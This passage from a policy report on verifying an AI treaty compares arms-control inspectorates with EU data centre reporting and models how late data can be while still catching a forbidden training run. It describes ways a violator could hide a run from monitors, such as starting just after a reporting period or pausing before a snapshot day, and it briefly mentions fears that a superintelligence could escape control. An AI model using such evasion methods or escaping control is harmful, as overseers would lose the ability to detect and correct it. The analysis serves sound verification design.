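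The exporter had recorded 20 tonnes of the second chemical as the first. Its exact figure for the second chemical was 11 tonnes. With that figure, the OPCW would have seen 35 tonnes missing for one chemical and 21 tonnes too many for the other, which suggests a mix-up. Because it has only the band, it sees an unexplained shortfall and has to write to both governments.

This correspondence takes a lot of effort. The OPCW has a special reply form for it and has issued a second version of the instructions, *Guide pour remplir le formulaire de réponse relatif aux disparités* (2024). OPCW (2025) describes a meeting at which 28 people from 16 countries compared methods of resolving mismatches. Records of individual shipments would not prevent typing errors but would make them much easier to trace, because each shipment has its own date, sender and recipient.

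The public sees only the number of mismatches, not the states or companies involved. Under the guidance, officials should leave the other state's name out of ordinary emails and refer to the case by a code. The counts also come out late. Those for 2023 appeared in November 2025, almost three years after the start of the period they cover. General summaries can be quicker. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) came out in September 2019.

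### The nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, call material accountancy a fundamental part of this work. Inspectors take the figures for one area of a plant and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

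Coarse data would make this sum useless. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If the operator rounded all four figures to the nearest 10 kg, each could be wrong by 5 kg and the result by 20 kg, enough for two bombs. Operators therefore have to give exact weights. States report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month, so entries can be up to about two months old when reported. The agency's timeliness goals determine how often inspectors check the material itself.

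The IAEA releases very little of what it learns through safeguards. Its standard safeguards agreement forbids it to publish this information or pass it to other states, although it may give its 35-state Board of Governors the specific information the board needs. The board may decide to publish summaries of a state's nuclear material if that state agrees.

Each year, the agency publishes its conclusions for groups of states. It concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. For states without the protocol, it concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. The agency also publishes the total amount of material under each type of agreement. A reader can find out which group a country is in, but not how much plutonium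 a particular plant holds.

Iran is the main exception. Because its programme is in dispute, the IAEA has sent the board frequent reports with exact figures, and they usually reach the press within days. The report of May 2025 put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade, at 408.6 kg. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors lost access to the material. When the agency reported again in September, it could only estimate that the stock had been 440.9 kg on 13 June. It still gave the figure to the nearest hundred grams, but the figure was almost twelve weeks old, and the inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was.

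### New START

New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from February 2011 to February 2026. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged a database of the missiles, launchers and bombers at each base, and they reported most changes within five days. By early 2023, they had exchanged about 25,000 such notifications and carried out 328 inspections. On some of these visits, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads.

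Every six months, the US State Department published three totals for each country: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads that counted against the limit, and all launchers. On 1 September 2022, the warhead totals were 1,420 for the United States and 1,549 for Russia.

Russia was one warhead below the limit, so rounding its total even to the nearest ten would have made it useless as evidence of compliance. The rounded figure, 1,550, could also have meant 1,554, which would be a violation. The US total could have been rounded to the nearest hundred without casting doubt on US compliance. The safe amount of rounding therefore depends on how far a total is from the limit, and a fixed rounding unit is most likely to hide a violation when the total is near the limit.

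### Detailed data go to whoever judges

The amount of detail that each recipient gets depends largely on who decides whether a state has complied.

| Treaty body or treaty | Who judges | What the judge works from | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | Each member state | All recordings and analyses | Reviewed events, through the seismological centre |
| IAEA | The agency and its board | Exact accounts for each plant, with inspections | Yearly conclusions for groups of states |
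| New START | The other party | Data for each base, with inspections | Half-yearly totals |
| OPCW | The organisation and its member states | Exact figures or bands for each site, yearly trade totals, inspections | Yearly counts |

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues fits the same pattern. It would send unfiltered data to the United States and China, and each would judge it for itself.

Chemical trade is an exception to this pattern. The OPCW has to check this trade using national totals, which leads to the 70% mismatch rate. Aggregation is not the only cause, because a typing error would also spoil a detailed record. But the OPCW cannot find the error from totals alone, so each case goes back to the governments, which hold the shipment records.

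States with good intelligence services don't depend on those records alone. In its *Condition 10(C) Report*, the US government says it reviews other states' compliance independently, using intelligence as well as declarations. Most of the OPCW's members have no comparable means of checking.

More detailed declarations make it easier to find what a state has left out. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it had to describe its whole chemical weapons programme. OPCW staff looked for gaps and contradictions and raised 26 issues over the next decade. In response, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical agents it had left out. A declaration of total tonnage alone would have left far fewer contradictions to find. Even so, 19 of the issues remained open at the end of 2024.

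New START shows what can happen when a verifier loses its detailed data. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States could still count missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. For September 2022, by contrast, it had Russia's exact declared number, although its inspectors had not been able to check samples since early 2020.

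Exact data about declared sites can miss undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared material at a nuclear centre near Baghdad and found it all accounted for, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same centre. The Additional Protocol was a response to this failure. An AI inspectorate could similarly miss a hidden cluster even with a perfect register of declared chips.

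### Where the comparison with AI fails

The CTBTO can be open with its members partly because its data are not very secret. Anyone with a seismometer can record a large explosion, and Coyne and colleagues mention a public research database that includes recordings from unofficial sources. The network mostly picks up earthquakes, mining blasts and other noise of little commercial value. Chip use, by contrast, is known mainly to the owner. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Competitors would also value a record of how busy the chips are.

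The test ban can also rely on physical evidence that AI monitoring lacks. Some radioactive particles come only from nuclear fission, so the right mixture in the air shows that a nuclear explosion has taken place. Similar traces have helped detect violations of other treaties, as when air measurements revealed illegal production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. A forbidden training run leaves no comparable substance in the air. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does permitted work on the same chips.

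CTBTO takes its own measurements, and each station signs its data digitally with a key held in tamper-resistant hardware, so recipients can detect any alteration. Most AI monitoring data would instead start as declarations by companies and governments, like the OPCW's. Meters that signed their readings could make power data more like CTBTO's seismic data, but somebody would still have to install them at every site, including undeclared ones.

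Half-yearly totals worked reasonably well for New START because arsenals change slowly. The American warhead total fell from 1,420 in September 2022 to 1,419 in March 2023. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, AI computing capacity multiplies by 2.5 to 3.3 each year, which means it grows by about 58% to 82% in six months. A six-month-old total would therefore be a much less accurate guide to a country's current chips than it was to its warheads.

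The OPCW's trade data are probably the closest match, because chips also pass between private companies in different countries. Officials can count chips and record their serial numbers, which removes the confusion over litres and concentrations. But a cargo could still leave in December and arrive in January, pass through a free port, or fall below one country's threshold but not another's. Units could also be confused in a new way, because many AI chips travel inside servers that hold eight of them. If the exporter counted servers and the importer counted chips, one would declare 1,000 and the other 8,000.

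## What do the EU's published data centre statistics show, and what do they hide?

The EU already collects data centre figures in roughly the way that cautious governments might want an AI monitoring body to. Operators send exact figures to a central database once a year. Officials keep the figures for individual sites secret and publish totals, averages and size bands. The EU built the database to track energy and water use, so it can't be expected to catch forbidden training runs, but it is a working example of an authority coarsening and delaying exact data on computing sites.

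### What operators report and what the public sees

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* requires every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year.

| What each site reports | What the public sees for each country |
|---|---|
| Name, owner, municipality, month of opening | Number of sites that reported |
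| Installed power of the computing equipment | Total, and number of sites in each size band |
| Energy used | Total |
| Water used | Total |
| Data for calculating efficiency ratios | Average ratios, also by type of site and size band |
| Server and storage capacity, data traffic | Nothing |

The public also gets the same totals and averages for the whole EU. Each government can see the figures for individual sites on its territory, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can see the figures for every site.

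Even the Commission's version lacks much of what an AI inspectorate would need. Operators do not have to state how many AI chips they have. They report a single annual energy figure, so a site that trained a model at full power for six months and then stood idle would look the same as one that ran at half power all year. If a site grows during the year, its operator reports a weighted average of its installed power. If the average is weighted by time, a site that expanded from 5 to 20 MW on 1 October would be reported as 8.75 MW and counted among the sites of 2 to 10 MW.

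### How much the size bands hide

Sites that have to report fall into four bands: 500 kW to 1 MW, 1 to 2 MW, 2 to 10 MW, and over 10 MW. By the rough conversion used earlier, 10 MW can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 950 MW site is in the same band as an 11 MW site, despite being 86 times as large. The bands therefore distinguish between small sites, but not between the sites most likely to train the largest models.

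Readers can recover some of this detail by combining the bands with the national total. If a country has one site over 10 MW, two between 2 and 10 MW, and a total installed power of 970 MW, the two smaller sites have between 4 and 20 MW together, so the large one must have between 950 and 966 MW. But in a country with 30 sites, all over 10 MW, and a total of 1,500 MW, the largest could have anything from 50 to 1,210 MW, so readers can't tell whether the country has a giant site.

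The averages reveal more than they seem to. One of them is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses. The Commission weights each average by energy use, so the national PUE depends on how much of the country's energy each size band consumes. With only two bands, a reader can calculate the share of the top one:

share of top band = (national PUE − PUE of lower band) / (PUE of top band − PUE of lower band)

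If the national figure is 1.30, the top band averages 1.20 and the lower band 1.50, the top band's share is (1.30 − 1.50) / (1.20 − 1.50), or two thirds. In a country that uses 2,000 gigawatt-hours, the largest sites would have used about 1,333 gigawatt-hours, a figure the tables do not include. Readers could separate all four bands using the other published ratios, for water, reused heat and renewable energy, although rounding would make the results less exact. An analyst could track the largest sites as a group from year to year this way, but could not tell which of them had grown.

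### Sites that never appear

A cluster of 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored facilities, draws about 21 kW, assuming 1.3 kW per chip for the chip, its share of the server and the cooling. That is about 4% of the EU's reporting threshold, so the database would cover such a cluster only if it were part of a larger data centre.

The more serious gap is that a site just below the threshold could hold about 380 H100s, at 1.3 kW each, without having to report. Under the same assumptions that 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, 380 chips would reach it in about a month. An AI agreement with that limit could not use the EU threshold, even if every operator complied.

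Data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection don't have to report, according to the European Data Centre Association's guide *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024). This exemption is reasonable for an environmental rule, but in an AI treaty it would leave out military training runs.

### How old the figures are

Operators have until 15 May 2027 to report to the database the electricity a site used on 1 January 2026, a delay of up to 16.5 months. In the age formula given earlier, the reporting period accounts for 12 of these months and the submission time for the other 4.5. If a training run lasted from January to March 2026, the operator could report its electricity use more than 13 months after the run ended.

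An earlier deadline would help only a little. EUDCA notes that Germany asks for its reports by 31 March, which saves about six weeks. Quarterly reporting would cut the worst-case delay to 7.5 months, even if the EU kept its current 4.5 months for submission.

Publication adds to the delay. Operators had until 15 September 2024 to submit the first reports, which covered 2023. The European Commission published its analysis in July 2025, when the figures for January 2023 were 30 months old. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, the world's AI computing capacity multiplies by about 10 to 20 in that time. The Commission also has an online dashboard of the national and EU totals.

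### The gap in the rule of three

The regulation includes a minimum-count rule like the one described earlier. The database may show an average for a type of site or a size band only if at least three data centres contribute to it. No minimum applies to national totals or to averages for all sites in a country.

If only one data centre in a country reported, the public tables would contain its installed power, its energy and water use, and all its efficiency ratios. If two reported, each operator could work out the other's figures. Yet Article 5(5) of the regulation requires officials to keep figures for individual sites confidential. The regulation has no provision for cases where a national total is also one site's figure.

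Extending the minimum to national totals would not be enough. The Commission also publishes an EU total, so it would need secondary suppression as well.

The rule is also weak where it does apply, because it counts data centres, not owners. Three sites owned by one company satisfy it, although their average reveals that company's performance. Because averages are weighted by energy, one large site can also dominate them. If a band contains equally busy sites of 950, 12 and 11 MW, the largest accounts for almost 98% of the average, which is therefore very close to that site's ratio. The dominance rule would block this average, but the regulation does not include it.

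### How complete the statistics are

Far more sites are missing because operators failed to report than because of secrecy rules. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, cite EU data showing that only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported. That implies that about 1,370 of some 2,140 eligible sites were missing. The Commission told them it considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the bad data were spread evenly among the sites, the database would have reliable figures for only 29% of eligible sites.

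EUDCA's guide suggests some reasons. Each member state sets its own penalties, and a state that has not yet written the underlying directive into national law probably has none. For the first year, operators could leave out their energy and water use if they had technical difficulties measuring it. Companies that rent out data centre space also had trouble answering the questions about servers, because their customers own the equipment. An AI body that relied on building owners to count chips would have the same problem.

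Incomplete reporting makes trends hard to read. If the share of sites that report rose from 36% to 50%, and the sites that began reporting were of average size, the EU's reported total would go up by 39% without a single new data centre. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects the electricity use of EU data centres to grow from 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 114 in 2030, or about 9% a year. The apparent 39% rise would equal almost four years of growth at that rate. A monitoring body would have to publish the number of missing sites alongside every total, and preferably compare only sites that reported in both years.

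The Commission does not have the data audited. It may introduce partial auditing or certification after a review due by the end of 2028, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft from July.

### The dispute over Article 5(5)

The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, provided for publication "in aggregated form" but lacked the current secrecy clause. Schmidt and Joyner found that in early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed an identical new article that would make all information on individual sites confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The final regulation of March 2024 included it almost word for word. The Commission told the reporters confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An unnamed official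 said the text reflected the many comments the Commission had received.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, and in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of the Belgian Constitutional Court, considered it a clear violation. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected mainly to the blanket presumption of secrecy and argued that officials should decide case by case which data deserve protection.

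According to EUDCA's guide, the clause is also hard to reconcile with the directive it is meant to implement. The directive requires governments to make operators publish figures for their own sites, but the regulation requires governments to keep the same figures secret. EUDCA expected each member state to choose between them.

According to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say*, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports counted 186 Dutch data centres above 500 kW in late 2025. Only 44 had published their electricity use and 47 their water use, yet Lighthouse Reports regarded the Netherlands as one of the more open countries. It sent requests to all 27 member states, and many authorities replied that they did not have the data or that the data were confidential.

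According to sources close to the Commission, its internal argument for secrecy is that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. The concern is serious, and statistical offices have the same worry about companies whose figures they expose. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also names confidentiality as one of the main difficulties with the reporting rules. But almost two thirds of operators failed to report even though the clause protected them. Secrecy was evidently not enough to make them comply, although we can't tell from the figures how many more would have failed to report without it. Penalties would probably do more than secrecy to get operators to report.

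The clause also sets no end date for the protection. Permanent secrecy seems excessive for annual energy figures, which can be more than four months old when they arrive and soon lose any value they have to a rival.

### Would removing the names be enough?

After the Commission cited Article 5(5) in response to an earlier request, Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, tried a compromise. In February 2026, Papaevangelou asked for data on each site in Greece, and if possible in the whole EU, with numbers replacing names. Papaevangelou argued that the public interest overrides commercial secrecy where information concerns emissions into the environment, and that the EU's highest court has interpreted this term broadly. Whether it covers electricity use is debatable, because the emissions usually come from a power station elsewhere. The Commission extended its deadline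 to 9 April and then replied in detail. Papaevangelou left open whether to take the matter further, which suggests that the Commission had refused at least part of the request.

Replacing names with numbers would offer little protection if the other figures remained exact. For example, 44 Dutch operators publish their electricity use, so anyone could find one of those values in the anonymous table and read off everything else that the site had reported. The Commission could make such matching harder by rounding the energy and water figures or replacing them with bands, which would still give researchers far more detail than a national total.

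### What the new labels will add

In May 2026, while the Commission was preparing the next stage of the scheme, a public label for each data centre, 35 members of the European Parliament asked it to delete the secrecy clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission kept the clause in the new rules, which were published on 21 September (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*). According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), the rules lift secrecy only for the information on the label, in the form in which it appears there. A site's total electricity use remains secret.

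Nine days later, Lighthouse Reports published *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), about its complaint to the committee, which examines breaches of the convention.

The label will grade each site from A to G for its use of energy and water. For energy, a PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A and anything above 1.9 gets a G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Because PUE is a ratio, sites of 11 MW and 950 MW can receive the same grade. The grade is more useful to an analyst who already knows a site's total power. If a site draws 100 MW, an A means that at least 87 MW goes to its computing equipment, while a G means that less than 53 MW does.

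For monitoring, the list of labelled sites may be more useful than the grades on the labels. The database will issue a label to every site that has reported, so outsiders could compare the list with satellite images and building permits to find large data centres without a label, which national totals don't allow. A missing label would not prove a violation, since the site might be exempt or below the threshold, but investigators would know which sites to ask about.

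The first labels are due by 15 August 2027 and will use data for 2026, so the oldest data will be 19.5 months old by then. If a government has not confirmed by 15 August of a later year that reporting is complete, the previous label can remain valid until 31 December, when its oldest data would be three years old.

The rules cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have had two months to object. According to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*, the rules were still under scrutiny on 10 November 2026, when the Spanish social democrat Nicolás González Casares called for consumption figures for every site in the Parliament's industry committee. The Parliament can reject such rules but cannot amend them. A rejection would stop the labels and leave the 2024 secrecy clause in force.

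## How late can data be and still reveal a training run before it ends?

A verifier who wants to stop a forbidden training run needs data before the run ends, whereas the three-year-old figures on some EU labels could still help someone who studies trends in energy use. The timing matters because, as Scher and colleagues explain, once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar deadline, and experts have argued since the 1970s about how to set it.

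### How the nuclear inspectorate sets its deadlines

The IAEA begins with the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. It assumes that the state has already prepared everything else, including secret workshops, staff who have practised with substitute materials, and the other parts of the bomb. The conversion times below come from the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022). The detection goals come from an earlier edition, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

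| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in chemical compounds or fresh fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals are for the sudden removal of a bomb's worth of material. For a state that takes small amounts over a long period, the deadline is one year after it starts, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

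Cochran objects that a state could turn metal into bomb parts in 10 days and still have almost three weeks before the detection goal expires. He considers 10 days realistic because, by his estimate, Los Alamos needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Even detection within the conversion time would leave no time for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff would hardly have time to report to the agency's board, let alone the board to the UN Security Council. Cochran adds that inspectors visit less often than the goals require, because the agency lacks money and member states resist. But the expert group that proposed the figures in 1977 meant them as provisional guidelines, and a state would also need time to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

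More frequent checks are not always possible. Kuperman and colleagues point out that weekly stocktaking would reveal the sudden loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium, but stocktaking at a large plant lasts about a week. They also write that the IAEA could not reach its target of a 90% to 95% chance of detecting such a loss, so it adopted a weaker standard that its instruments could meet. Annual accounts at a large reprocessing plant could miss the loss of more than 30 bombs' worth of plutonium.

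The agency accepts later detection in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, reasoning that diverted material is of little use without a hidden plant to process it. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors can find every hidden plant. An AI body could not use this reasoning to relax its deadlines, because a party could carry out a forbidden training run in a declared data centre.

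### How long a training run takes

The closest AI equivalent to conversion time is the length of the training run. The developer already has the chips, code and data, and only the computation remains:

run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation here means the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. At 40% utilisation, and with the H100's top speed rounded to 10^15 FLOP per second, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 25 million seconds, or 289 days.

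| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |

The top row is the limit above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training. The bottom row is roughly the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in July 2026 as the largest known run. The largest known data centre then had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It could have repeated the Grok 4 run in three weeks and reached the treaty limit in an hour.

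These times would double at half the utilisation, and would be 2.5 times shorter with the faster number format and 50% utilisation assumed in the earlier 16-chip example. A developer probably couldn't achieve the shortest times, because each training step depends on the one before, and a step can't be spread over ever more chips without losing efficiency.

Some verification research focuses on longer runs. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months. In three months, 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16 times the draft treaty's limit. A verification system designed for runs of that length could miss a party that used 10,000 chips to cross the limit in three days.

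The largest commercial runs take months. Epoch AI estimates from 38 leading language models that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably in 2027, because longer runs would waste money. Extending the trend gives a typical length of about seven months at the end of 2026, though with wide uncertainty.

The nine-month limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start allows more days of computing but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If each dollar of computing becomes more effective by a factor of e^g per year, a run of T years yields an amount proportional to

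T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the combined annual growth rate from better algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and hardware by a factor of 1.35. That gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a test of an earlier version of this model, found that past runs had stayed within all but the shortest of the model's limits on run length. But the data did not support the model's account of how developers choose that length. The calculation also applies to a developer who wants value for money, whereas a violator would also want to finish before anyone noticed and might pay for more chips to do so.

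### The chance that a report arrives during the run

Suppose that each report covers P days and comes out L days after that period ends. The lag L includes submission, processing and any embargo, so it is the age formula given earlier without the reporting period. If a run starts at a random moment, the wait until the period ends is equally likely to be anything from 0 to P days. The report then comes out L days later. For a run of T days, it arrives in time if the wait is shorter than T − L, which has a probability of

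chance of a report in time = (T − L) / P

A negative result counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The table assumes that the body publishes each report one day after the period ends.

| Reporting | 289-day run | 29-day run | 2.9-day run | Reports always arrive in time for runs longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 days |
| Monthly | 100% | 93% | 6% | 31 days |
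| Quarterly | 100% | 31% | 2% | 91 days |
| Yearly | 79% | 8% | 0.5% | 366 days |

A one-day lag is optimistic for anything but automatic readings. The quarterly report described earlier allowed 45 days for submission and processing. With that lag, no report on a 29-day run would arrive in time, even if operators filed one every day. The lag would matter much less for the 289-day run, where it would lower the chance that yearly reporting reveals the run before it ends from 79% to 67%. A body that wants to catch short runs therefore has to shorten the lag before it asks for more frequent reports.

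The formula also assumes that a report reveals the run even if the run began on the last day the report covers. But a single day of training would hardly show in a quarterly electricity total. If a run has to last 10 days before it stands out, those 10 days count as part of the lag.

A violator who knows the calendar will start just after a reporting period ends. The first report covering the run then comes out P + L days later, so the verifier learns of the run before it ends only if T is greater than P + L. Under yearly reporting with a one-day lag, the chance of catching the 289-day run in time falls from 79% with a random start date to zero.

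The run-time formula turns this worst case into a limit on cluster size. If the data can be A days old, they arrive in time only for clusters smaller than

total FLOP / (A × 86,400 × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| Greatest age of the data | Largest cluster for a run of 10^24 FLOP | Largest cluster for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
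| 2 days (daily reports) | 14,500 chips | 1.4 million chips |
| 31 days (monthly reports) | 930 chips | 93,000 chips |
| 195 days (quarterly reports with an embargo) | 150 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 410 days (yearly reports) | 70 chips | 7,100 chips |

Quarterly data with an embargo could therefore work for the clusters of up to 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves outside monitored facilities, but would come far too late for a large data centre.

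If reports record only what the chips are doing on the last day of the period, a developer can also hide a training run by saving the half-trained model, giving the chips permitted work for that day and then resuming. Similarly, the IAEA's glossary lists borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection as a way to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. A meter that adds up all chip use since the last report would defeat the developer's trick, because it would include the days before the pause.

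### Time to analyse and respond

To stop a run after a report arrives, somebody has to notice the anomaly, rule out innocent explanations and persuade governments to act. If this takes R days, the chance of acting in time is (T − L − R) / P.

Suppose analysts need 14 days and governments another 30. Even with next-day data, governments would act only after 45 days, 16 days after a 29-day run had ended. With quarterly data and an embargo, action could take as long as 239 days. That would leave 50 days of a 289-day run but would come almost four weeks after the end of a seven-month run. Cochran's objection to the nuclear goals applies here too, and faster data can't fully answer it. If a run lasts less than 44 days, governments have to act faster, for example by agreeing in advance that a site must suspend work while inspectors investigate an alarm.

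Stopping a run on its last day would achieve little, because developers save copies of a model during training, and a model that is 95% trained may be nearly as capable as the finished one. A verifier might therefore aim to intervene before the halfway point. For the 289-day run, quarterly data with a 60-day embargo always arrive before the end, but they have only a 44% chance of arriving before the halfway point, even if analysis takes no time.

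False alarms limit how often analysts can usefully check the data. The guidelines that Kuperman and colleagues describe allow a false-alarm rate of just under 5%. If an AI body checked 60 large sites at that rate, quarterly checks would produce about 12 false alarms a year, and daily checks about 1,100. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them or switch off the equipment. The body could raise the threshold for an alarm, but each check would then miss more real violations. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that experts had not agreed on how to divide effort between faster and more sensitive detection.

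### What unpredictable dates change

A violator can exploit the inspection schedule only if it knows the dates. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) models the timing of inspections as a game between an inspector and a party that may break the rules at most once in a given period. The inspector makes an agreed number of inspections and must detect the violation within a *critical time*. For a forbidden training run, the critical time is the length of the run minus any time needed to respond.

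A simplified version shows the value of surprise. Suppose a run takes exactly one calendar month and the inspector can check four times a year, either by visiting or by ordering every data centre without warning to report its current work by the next day. If the violator knows the four dates, it can pick a month without a check and avoid detection. If the inspector secretly picks four of the twelve months at random, the chance of detection is one third, whichever month the violator chooses.

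Much of this advantage disappears if the violator can count the checks. Suppose it waits until December. In two years out of three, the inspector will have already used all four checks, and the violator can train without being caught. In the other years, it knows a check is still to come and doesn't train. The inspector can prevent this by replacing the fixed quota with an independent one-in-three chance of a check each month. That still averages four checks a year, but past checks no longer help the violator predict the next one.

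*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies a more general version in which the violator can count the inspector's visits and may intend several violations. It finds that the inspector does better by committing to a policy in advance. An AI body could therefore announce the monthly probability of a check without revealing the dates. Member states would also find this easier to accept than complete secrecy.

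Surprise is less useful if the damage grows steadily each day a violation continues. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) analyses games in which the violator wants to remain undetected for as long as possible. Suppose there is one inspection during the year and another at the end that always uncovers the violation. If the violator can watch for the first inspection and adapt, the best date for it is the middle of the year. The violator then has about 183 days before detection, whether it starts on 1 January or just after the inspection. The inspector loses nothing by announcing the date, because the violator would see the inspection anyway.

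If the violator must choose a starting date in advance, a secret inspection date shortens the expected delay to 365/e, or about 134 days, where e is about 2.718. In that case, the inspector should choose a random date in roughly the first 63% of the year. If the violator can watch for inspections before deciding when to start, k evenly spaced inspections give a delay of 365/(k + 1) days, so three inspections would reduce it to 91 days.

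The game with a critical time fits a single forbidden run better, because detection might still stop a 29-day run on day 28 but not on day 30. The game without a fixed deadline suits a secret research programme of many small experiments, where the violator learns more with each extra week. An AI body might therefore need surprise checks on large clusters but could check research on a published schedule.

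Avenhaus and Krieger also mention that surprise inspections are hard to organise and burden operators. Surprise requests for data should be easier, since a meter can store its readings until somebody asks for them.

### When late detection still deters

Inspections can also prevent violations that they would probably not catch. Suppose a finished run is worth G to the violator, getting caught in time costs it B, and the chance of getting caught in time is D. On average, the violation does not pay if

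D × B > (1 − D) × G

With a one-in-three chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than twice as large as the gain. Quarterly reports give a 2% chance of detecting a 2.9-day run, so the penalty has to be 49 times as large as the gain.

Data that arrive after the run, when the violator already has the model, can still improve these odds if they prove the violation and a penalty follows. If the chance of eventual proof is Q and the size of the penalty is F, late detection alone deters when Q × F is greater than G. For example, a party that expects to lose access to new chips might decide that one model is not worth it. This requires the body to keep exact records for years.

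Detecting a training run after it ends is of little use if the finished model makes its owner immune to punishment or escapes control. Scher and colleagues fear that an aligned superintelligence could give whoever controlled it unrivalled military and economic power, making the threat of later sanctions empty. They also fear that a superintelligence might escape control, leaving nobody to punish.

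Other AI rules would have later deadlines. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that, before deploying a new model widely, developers must test how useful it is for building weapons of mass destruction. If a developer skipped the tests, the verifier would have until deployment to find out, which could allow weeks or months more.

The games by Avenhaus and Krieger also give a rule for violations whose value grows with time. If the violator gains d for each undetected day and loses b when detected, it benefits from the violation only when the expected delay before detection is longer than b/d days. Suppose the penalty equals the gains from 100 days of secret research. Two evenly spaced inspections a year would not deter the violation, because the expected delay would be 122 days, but three would deter it by reducing the delay to 91 days.

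Nobody knows these values for a real government. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence essentially non-quantifiable and says only that it should rise with the agency's ability to detect violations.

### Why data on construction and deliveries can be older

A verifier can start looking for evidence before the run begins. Before a violator can train on a new cluster, it has to build or convert a building, connect the power and install the chips. A record of an event that happens W days before the run starts gives the verifier W + T days, instead of T, to detect the run before it ends.

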